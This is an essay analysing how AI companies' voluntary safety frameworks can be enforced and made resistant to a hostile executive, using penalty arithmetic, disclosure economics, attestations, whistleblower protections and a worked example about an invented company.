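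An unsympathetic government can also punish a company for keeping its commitments. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

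That dispute concerned limits on how a customer could use the models and not the RSP, but the same pressure could apply to a safeguard. If keeping a commitment costs the company R, the penalty for breaking it has to satisfy

p × F > G + R

In the earlier example, with G at $90 million and a 50 percent chance of detection, a threatened loss of $200 million in government business would raise the necessary penalty from $180 million to $580 million.

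Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These steps are useful, and not all of the companies would have taken them alone. But the accord creates no penalty, and the administration that negotiated it can stop checking on compliance. The accord may be most useful legally as a basis for deception claims against companies that falsely say they kept their commitments.

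### One enforcer or several

Having several enforcers helps because a company would have to satisfy or outlast all of them. Politicians of both parties have already challenged OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that a Republican attorney general filed the first suit by a state in June, over harm to users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states jointly demanded answers from the company after the Hugging Face attack.

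As with vetoes, another enforcer adds little if the same event could disable it along with the others. Suppose three states each have an independent 30 percent chance of acting on a breach. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If there is also a 40 percent chance that Congress has pre-empted all their laws, the chance that at least one acts drops to 39 percent. A fourth state would raise it to 46 percent, but a European regulator with the same 30 percent chance of acting would raise it to 58 percent, because Congress can't pre-empt European law.

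State laws also share weaknesses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the more demanding state bills failed while those resembling existing industry practice passed. California, New York and Illinois have separate prosecutors, but their statutes are so similar that a company could probably use a gap in one to avoid the others as well.

Having multiple enforcers also burdens careful companies, which may get conflicting instructions, pay for several investigations of the same incident, and see each voluntary disclosure cited in a complaint. Their lawyers will then advise them to disclose less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly and completely, while keeping the full penalty for those that outsiders discover first. Under that rule, publishing its 80 incidents would have cost OpenAI less than leaving them out.

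## Making abandonment visible

A prosecutor, customer or employee can act on a breach only after learning about it, and an administrator who has stopped following a framework has no reason to say so. A framework can therefore require the company to produce specified evidence of compliance on set dates, so that people notice if the evidence stops.

### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why withholding information can reveal it. Suppose five companies have tested their safeguards, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5, and each can prove its score. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume that the three silent companies average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes as well. The last two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also gains by publishing.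 Only the company with a 1 stays silent, so outsiders can work out its score.

Economists call this unraveling. It depends on several conditions, and AI companies don't reliably meet them.

Outsiders can treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news only if they know it has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news. An AI company can similarly say that its tests aren't finished. A deadline mostly removes this excuse, because a company without results by then has broken the rule even if its tests really are unfinished.

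Disclosure also has to be provable and have few drawbacks. Publishing the results of attacks on a safeguard might help attackers, so a company may have a good reason to withhold them. *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case of a company that can't predict what its audience wants. Investors might dislike a long testing period and regulators a short one, so a nervous company would rather not publish how long it tested. A duty to publish prevents the company from withholding that figure.

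Finally, a missing report works as a warning only if people notice it and infer that something may be wrong. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films and found that those withheld from critics before release earned more at the American box office than comparable films. Some filmgoers evidently didn't take the missing reviews as a warning. Few people will keep track of an AI company's reporting dates, so a framework should assign an outside body to announce when a report is late.

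Heavier penalties for withholding information could reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who discloses less often as damages or the chance of getting caught rise. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something sold without disclosure. The result may not carry over to AI, since most victims of a dangerous model would not be its buyers. Still, it's safer to penalise the missed date, and a prosecutor would then not have to prove what the company knew.

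In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a national security letter, a demand for customer data that usually comes with a gag order. The company left that statement out of the next year's report. Users noticed the omission, and the chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way.

### Signed statements on fixed dates

An attestation is a signed, dated statement that named duties have been carried out, due on a fixed schedule. For example, on the first working day of each quarter, the head of testing could attest that every model released in the previous quarter had at least 21 days of testing. The finance chief could attest that the testers received their promised share of computing power.

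A report's due date shouldn't depend on a release or a finding, because an administrator can postpone either. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so the report following the August 2026 one won't be late until February 2027. A fixed quarterly date would cut the longest wait from six months to three.

How much a missed attestation reveals depends on how often honest companies miss one. Suppose a compliant company misses 2 percent of its dates, through illness or muddle, and a non-compliant one misses 60 percent, because somebody refuses to sign a false statement. By Bayes' rule, a miss multiplies the odds of non-compliance by

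0.60 / 0.02 = 30

If outsiders had put the chance of non-compliance at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds become 30 to 9 and the chance rises to 77 percent. An attestation that arrives on time is much weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, and lowers the chance from 10 to about 4 percent.

| Situation | Compliant company misses | Non-compliant company misses | Odds multiplied by | Chance of non-compliance after a miss |
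|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy deadline, reluctant signers | 2% | 60% | 30 | 77% |
| Deadline that is hard to meet | 20% | 60% | 3 | 25% |
| Signers who will sign anything | 2% | 10% | 5 | 36% |

Attestations should therefore be so easy to complete that an honest company has almost no excuse for missing one. The signers also have to be people who would hesitate to lie.

American accounting law gives some evidence on whether signatures have that effect. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify each quarterly and annual report. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

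That August, Weston Smith, the finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, balked at certifying accounts he knew to be false. He later testified that he signed after the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, pressed him. Smith went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted to the fraud. The certification requirement helped turn an insider into a witness within about seven months, though it didn't prevent the false statement.

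Broader studies disagree about how much investors learn from certification. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no noticeable difference in share price reactions between companies that did so on time and those that didn't. Beverly Hirtle found that bank shares rose on certification, and linked the gains to how opaque the banks were. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the act companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting estimates but more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act changed many rules at once, so the shift can't be attributed to certification alone. An AI company could respond similarly by completing all 21 days of testing with inexperienced testers.

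An attestation should record facts, such as the number of days of testing, because a signer who thinks the risks are imaginary can honestly call almost any safeguard adequate. Collecting signatures from the people who did the work also helps, since they know what happened and may take the danger seriously. An administrator can replace a reluctant signer, so the company should have to announce each change of signer and let the departing signer comment.

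### What a company has to publish

Outsiders can notice a change only if they have the earlier version. Dated copies of one filing made a recent change obvious. Zinner recounts that Anthropic first told investors in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, then said in the next amendment that it had met it.

Marked-up comparisons save readers from hunting for differences. When Anthropic updated its policy page in April 2026, it linked no comparison for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. One would have been hard to read because so much of the text was new. For a rewrite on that scale, a company could publish a list of every old commitment and say whether it had kept, changed or dropped each one. An outside body should check the list, because a company can leave things out, as OpenAI did with its tests of fine-tuned models.

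An administrator can also hollow out a framework without editing it, which calls for regular figures as well as documents.

| Figure to publish each quarter | What a change may reveal | How an administrator could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time testers, and vacancies in named posts | A shrinking team | Count other engineers as testers |
| Safety work's share of computing power | A promise the company isn't keeping | Count ordinary product work as safety work |
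| Days and expert hours spent testing each model | Rushed testing | Count automated runs as expert hours |
| Overrides and waivers | Leaders setting findings aside | Press the officer to withdraw an objection first |
| Missed goals, in their original wording | Slipping priorities | Retire a goal before its date |

The company should write "none" where there is nothing to report, because a blank could mean either no overrides or no record of them. If it changes a definition, it should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for a year. Reporting computing power as a share gives rivals less information than reporting the total, although even a share may be sensitive. Good leaders will have to explain some harmless dips, such as testers moving to an urgent security fix.

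### Anthropic's Roadmap archive

Anthropic already publishes a good record of its goals. Anthropic (2026) lists twelve dated changes made to its Frontier Safety Roadmap between April and October, including one that corrected a mistyped deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording of each goal with its target date and status.

Readers can use this record to follow a goal over time. In April the company set 15 May as the deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security, which included listing the necessary components and estimating costs. In May it moved the date to 30 September and explained that it had shifted people to broader security work. In October it marked the project complete, noting that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" and had given physical security controls less attention in favour of other work.

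The alignment goal had a less clear outcome. Anthropic had promised that by 1 October it would check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It also planned to thoroughly test its arguments that the models were safe. On 19 October it retired the goal. It had run the data check but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. It had also tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended.

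The reason for dropping the data check sounds sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the shortfall voluntarily. But the company labelled the goal "retired" 18 days after its deadline, whereas an outside judge might have called it partly missed. The change also left the Roadmap's alignment section with no dated goal, only an ongoing plan to update the published constitution.

The clearest success was Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks, which beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. But even here, Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and it promised a fuller account later.

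Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The archive makes changes to that plan visible, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from setting easy goals. One current goal is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it hasn't, so Anthropic can meet the goal without publishing a proposal. A drafter could have an outside body grade each goal against its original wording. The drafter could also count any goal that Anthropic retires after its deadline as missed unless that body agrees otherwise.

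### Staff as witnesses

Employees can see things that no published figure would show. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities after speaking up.

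Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

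AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the reporting channel covers breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. That limit would matter under a hostile successor, who could deprive the testers of resources without breaching the framework unless it set a minimum level. A drafter could also require the company to publish each quarter how many reports it received and how many it upheld.

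The 200 or more employees who receive Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports can also serve as witnesses, since they can compare the private and public versions. The company expects them to object if the redactions hide too much. Suppose each reader has an independent 1 percent chance of speaking up about a misleading report. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. That chance falls to about 18 percent if there are only 20 readers, or if the administrator picks 200 loyal ones who each have a 0.1 percent chance of speaking up. The policy doesn't say how the company chooses the 200, so a drafter should require that they be chosen at random from across the company.

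Contracts can silence employees after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or face the possibility of losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses.

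A secret agreement of this kind means outsiders can't take a former employee's silence as a sign of satisfaction, since that person may have promised not to speak. Anthropic now promises that no such clause will prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself. A law or an individual contract would protect staff better than a policy the company can amend.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegality. If a company moves a safeguard from its legal framework to a voluntary policy, an employee who reports that the company is neglecting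 it may therefore lose protection.

Sarbanes–Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that these employees don't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. An employee who reports a false safety attestation might be protected if the company had shown it to investors.

### Ten people inside a careless company

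Witnesses have to stay at the company long enough to see something. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines ten employees who worry about misaligned AI at a company where most people don't. They have little political capital and perhaps 3 percent of the computing power. They can gather evidence of danger, do alignment research and add safety measures, but the measures have to be cheap and nearly effortless for everyone else, or colleagues will remove them. The company keeps these employees because tolerating them is easier than firing them. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk, especially if outside researchers gave them ready-to-use techniques.

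Commenters doubted this. One, drawing on his experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure disrupts somebody's work, though he said that reviewing records of internal AI use after the fact might come close to disrupting nobody's. He also thought the group's share of computing power would be closer to 0.3 percent. Others expected the company to keep the ten away from important information, stop hiring people like them, or move its riskiest work to a small trusted group.

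Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He says most of those he has spoken to left because the job was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. Other commenters valued resignation because it can serve as a public warning. One counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. But the commenters disagreed about what several of these departures meant, and one former employee said that distrust of the leadership had influenced him much more than any particular safety policy.

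If well-informed colleagues can't agree on why someone resigned, the public is unlikely to work it out. A framework can make departures easier to interpret by letting anyone who leaves a named safety post file a statement with the outside reviewer, and by requiring the company to announce the vacancy within days. It can also make staying more worthwhile, because the ten can refuse to sign a false attestation even if they can't change a decision. The choice between staying and leaving therefore depends partly on how many critical observers would remain, since the last one to resign leaves the company with none.

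### Rules with an organisation behind them

Isolated employees may each see a problem and still do nothing. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) found a similar pattern in national constitutions. It tested six political rights using data on constitutions since 1946. Because governments choose which rights to promise, it compared countries that were similarly likely to adopt a right. Only rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to unionise and to form political parties, were associated with better treatment in practice. Chilton and Versteeg's later book added freedom of religion to this group and found no such improvement for free speech or the ban on torture.

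*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* explains that citizens first have to agree that the government has crossed a line, then trust that enough others will join them in resisting. A union or a church can help with both, and it has its own reasons to defend the right that lets it exist. Matching countries can't remove every difference between them, so the finding remains a correlation.

This suggests that a framework should give a standing staff group specific rights, such as receiving every attestation, meeting during working hours and questioning the safety officer each quarter. The group would then have an interest in keeping those rights even when its members disagreed about AI risk. An existing union might fill this role, although its members could reasonably care more about pay. A group friendly to management could defend the administrator, as most of OpenAI's staff did in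 2023.

*The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) argues that adding more rights can give governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. A framework with 60 reporting duties could have the same problem, because an administrator could carry out the 50 easiest and cite them when asked about the other ten.

### When nobody reacts

Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Publicity, too, can slow a company determined to abandon its framework but can't stop it. xAI released a model whose published score broke the company's own limit, and the model stayed on the market. An administrator who thinks the risks are imaginary may not be embarrassed by a breach, and may present it as common sense.

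People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Studies of hospital monitors have found that between 72 and 99 percent of alarms don't require action, and staff learn to ignore or silence them. If twelve compliant AI companies each had to file one attestation a quarter and missed 2 percent of them, there would be about one false alarm a year across the industry. If each company instead had to file ten statements a month, there would be about 29 false alarms a year, and few reporters would still be checking by the end of the year.

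A drafter can make the framework depend less on public attention by deciding in advance what happens when an attestation is late. The outside body could post a notice after three days and open an inquiry after ten, with no new release allowed until the attestation arrives. Customers' contracts could allow a refund from the same date. Each step needs a named person who is responsible for taking it and doesn't work for the administrator.

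## Testing a draft against a hostile successor: a worked example

Clauses that look sound individually can still leave a loophole. To find it, someone has to read the whole draft as a person trying to evade it would. Existing scorecards for frameworks don't test for such loopholes.

### What the scorecards measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process.

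The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best peer practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20 percent and 75 percent achievable by copying peers.

A drafter can use these scores to find missing parts, but they are a poor guide to whether a framework would survive new leaders. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether commitments were present, which does not show that a company designed them well or would keep them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy shared the top score, 50 percent, for halting development when safeguards fall short, but Anthropic dropped the implied pause nine months after that version took effect. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leaders can decide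 without the group.

None of the 65 criteria covers who can amend or waive the framework, or who can dismiss the officer who applies it. A company could score the full 54 percent, and its board could then remove most of the provisions that earned that score in a single meeting.

Graders do notice some changes, but only after companies have made them. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down when it replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found weaker pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

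### A procedure for judging a draft

1. Choose a successor, a release the draft ought to hold back, and a date. Give the successor every power that comes with the job.
2. Take the successor's possible moves one at a time, using the most convenient reading of each clause that a person could defend in public.
3. For each move, record whose consent the successor needs, how long it takes, what outsiders see and when, and who can act.
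4. Repeat the exercise with a successor who takes the risks seriously, and record the delay and cost.
5. Repair the draft and run both versions again, because a repair can open a new gap.

Someone other than the drafter should play the successor, because the drafter knows what the words were supposed to mean. A lawyer who earns a bonus for each loophole found would be a good choice.

The dates matter as much as the consents. Outsiders' warning time is

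W = R − D

where R is the day of the release and D is the day outsiders can first know about the move. If W is zero or negative, they learn about it too late to prevent anything. A clause binds if the successor can't complete the move by day R without the consent of someone they can't remove. If it doesn't bind, a long warning time is the next best thing, provided that somebody can use it.

### An invented company and its two drafts

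This example uses an invented AI company, Tarn, and invented names, dates, sums and probabilities. Tarn plans to release a model called Tarn 5 on day 60. The model is good enough at hacking to cross the company's threshold. Each day of general sales is worth $3 million.

On day 0 a new chief executive, Marsh, takes over. She sincerely thinks that AI-assisted cyberattacks are a scare story.

The strengthened draft relies on a panel appointed by three outside organisations. Tarn's charter protects the panel's powers, and the panel publishes every request it receives and its answer.

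| Clause | Weak draft | Strengthened draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model reaches the threshold if Tarn concludes that it gives attackers significant help | A model reaches it by completing 60 percent of an outside tester's secret attack scenarios; the panel settles disputed wording within 14 days, and the stricter reading applies meanwhile |
| Default | Tarn tests models "as appropriate" | No release without 21 days of outside testing and ten full-time testers at Tarn; above the threshold, only vetted customers get access until an outside red team has failed for 1,000 hours |
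| Decision-maker | The chief executive decides after hearing the safety officer | The officer must also sign; only the panel can appoint or remove the officer, and its chosen deputy fills any vacancy |
| Amendment | A majority of the board can change the text | Loosening takes five of seven directors, the panel's consent and 60 days' notice, and covers only models whose training starts later; only the panel can grant waivers |
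| Outside review | Tarn seeks review "where useful" | A reviewer chosen by the panel must report before general release; dismissal needs a stated cause and the panel's consent |
| Attestation | Tarn reports on progress periodically | The officer and the head of testing sign a statement of testing days and staff numbers every quarter |

The weak draft is realistic. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' commitments on pausing. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy.

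### Marsh and the weak draft

On her first day, Marsh concludes that Tarn 5 doesn't give attackers significant help, because criminals already have hacking tools. She believes this, so she doesn't need to lie. Nothing else now blocks the model's release.

The successor doesn't need the other five moves for this launch, but they would make the next launch easier, and working through them shows other gaps in the draft.

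| Move | Whose consent she needs | How long it takes | What outsiders see, and when | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret the threshold | Nobody's | 1 day | The new reading in the release report, day 60 | A prosecutor, if the report is misleading |
| Replace the officer | Nobody's | 1 day | A departure, whenever a reporter notices | The former officer, by speaking out |
| Cut the testing team | Nobody's | 1 week | Nothing, unless somebody talks | Staff |
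| Seek a waiver | Nobody's, since she makes the decision herself | No time | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amend the text | Four of seven directors | Until the board meets on day 45 | The new text, by day 75 | The directors; later, a prosecutor |
| Dismiss the reviewer | Nobody's | 1 day | Nothing, unless the reviewer is free to comment | The reviewer |

Outsiders get no warning of the new interpretation. They could learn of it on release day and complain, as they did about OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause, but Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

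The officer and the testers have no protection either. Lawfare summarises an argument by Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School that internal teams will not survive unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Lawfare adds that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. Those researchers left for various reasons, but Marsh could cause a similar loss of safety staff by reassigning people.

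If California's law covers Tarn, the company has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so the public might not learn of the amendment adopted on day 45 until day 75. Outsiders' warning time would then be 60 − 75, or minus 15 days. Even once they knew, they would have little power. Rost notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

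They might not notice what had changed, either. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. The figure was 30 percent when accounts got credit for naming the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts failed to clearly identify 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened one.

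An AI system did most of Zhu's coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the study still supports a simple remedy. California requires companies to explain why they changed a framework, and Zhu would also require them to list each change. In one Anthropic revision, a marked-up comparison showed all five material changes, while the written notes alone left two unclear. Tarn's strengthened draft should therefore require an itemised list of changes with every notice of amendment.

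### Marsh and the strengthened draft

Marsh starts again on day 1, asking the panel to rule that an attack counts only if the model completes it with its misuse filters on. The panel refuses. On day 22 the outside tester publishes its finding that Tarn 5 completed 68 percent of the scenarios.

| Move | Whose consent she needs | How long it takes | What outsiders see, and when | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
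| Reinterpret the threshold, day 1 | The panel's | 14 days | Her request and the refusal, by day 15 | The panel |
| Replace the officer, day 16 | The panel's | 14 days | Her request and the refusal, by day 30 | The panel, and the deputy if she locks the officer out |
| Cut the testing team, day 20 | Nobody's, down to ten testers | 1 day | Staff numbers in the next attestation, day 91 | Staff, by telling the reviewer |
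| Seek a waiver, day 23 | The panel's | 14 days | Her request and the refusal, by day 37 | The panel |
| Amend the text, day 24 | Five directors' and the panel's | 60 days | An itemised list of changes, day 24 | Directors, the panel, customers and staff |
| Dismiss the reviewer, day 38 | The panel's | 14 days | Her request and the refusal, by day 52 | The panel |

Outsiders now have 45 days' warning of the attempt to reinterpret the threshold. The amendment can't help Marsh with this launch even if everyone agrees to it, because Tarn 5 began training under the old text. On day 60 she can't lawfully offer the model to the general public.

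Marsh can still weaken the testing team. Tarn had 14 testers, and Marsh removes four without asking anyone. She then replaces six of the remaining ten with new graduates, which keeps the headcount at ten. The last attestation was due on the day she arrived, so the next one isn't due until a month after the planned release.

A 60-day period falls between quarterly dates about a third of the time, since (91 − 60) / 91 ≈ 0.34. The fix is to keep the quarterly dates and also require a fresh attestation within the 14 days before any general release. The attestation should state how many testers have at least two years' experience, and the default clause should also set a minimum for that number.

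### Where the strengthened draft still fails

Marsh can break the rules by ordering engineers to bypass the officer's signature and putting Tarn 5 on general sale on day 60. Everyone can see the breach at once, because the tester has already published the 68 percent result. But if she expects the lawful route to take another 60 days, the early release is worth $180 million, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million.

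Tarn could have deposited money with an outside party and agreed to forfeit it after a proven breach. With a 95 percent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed about $190 million, since 180 / 0.95 ≈ 189.5. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to exceed $1.8 billion. The published test result therefore makes a deterrent affordable, at least for a company with $190 million in cash. The deposit might not stop an executive who thinks the rule is absurd and is willing to lose money over it.

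The panel is another weak point, because only a favourable ruling on the wording or a waiver could free Tarn 5 by day 60, and the panel decides both. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the panel would yield to pressure, and that it would then yield on everything. Giving the two decisions to separate bodies, each with an independent 20 percent chance of yielding, would raise Marsh's chance of success to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, because she would need only one of them to yield. Adding a second body would protect Tarn only if each request needed approval from both, which would lower her chance to 0.2², or 4 percent.

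She could also wait. With two years instead of 60 days, she could court the organisations that appoint the panel, make the officer's job so unpleasant that the officer resigns, and bring in directors who share her views. An amendment could then cover the next model from the start of its training. The strengthened draft mostly provides a delay, and its value depends on whether anyone uses that time to replace Marsh or pass a law.

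The draft also doesn't stop her from using Tarn 5 inside the company, where a model with these abilities could do damage too. Restricting internal use needs a separate clause.

### The same clauses under a sympathetic executive

Suppose the new chief executive is Lind, who takes the danger seriously. Under the weak draft, she would still test Tarn 5 properly, find the problem and improve the filters. The strengthened draft requires her to take more steps, most of them one after another.

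| Step | Days under the weak draft | Days under the strengthened draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | 14 | 21 |
| Improving the filters | 30 | 30 |
| Attacking the filters | 10 | 18 |
| Outside review | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

Ten outside experts, each working 40 hours a week, take 18 days to reach a combined 1,000 hours. Lind could release the model on day 60 under the weak draft but has to wait until day 83 under the strengthened one. The 23-day delay costs Tarn $69 million in general sales and keeps the model from customers who wanted it for legitimate work, but the longer tests might find a flaw that Lind's own tests would have missed.

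Some of the delay is unnecessary. The reviewer could start while the red team is working and take two days at the end to check the final results. Tarn 5 would then be ready on day 71, and the cost would fall to $33 million. Marsh would gain nothing from this change, because the reviewer would still have to report before the general release.

Small updates cost more than the launch. If Tarn issues eight a year, each worth $500,000 a day, holding each one for 21 days costs $84 million. A three-day check on a sample of the secret scenarios would reduce that to $12 million. Marsh would call Tarn 5 a small update, so the outside tester should decide what qualifies, and any large rise in the sample score should trigger the full 21 days.

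Lind would also have trouble correcting a mistake. If she found the scenarios were too easy and the 60 percent threshold caught harmless models, she would need the panel, five directors and 60 days' notice to change the rule, and Tarn 5 would still fall under the old one. Letting the outside tester replace faulty scenarios immediately, if it judges the new ones at least as demanding, would help her more than it would help Marsh.

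These repairs reduce the cost of delaying a major launch to $33 million, which the drafter can compare with the harm the clauses would prevent under Marsh. If there is a 23 percent chance that someone like her is in charge, that harm has to be about 3.3 times the cost, or roughly $110 million per launch, to justify the delay. This assumes the clauses always hold. If they hold only half the time and nobody reacts to the breaches, the figure doubles to about $220 million.
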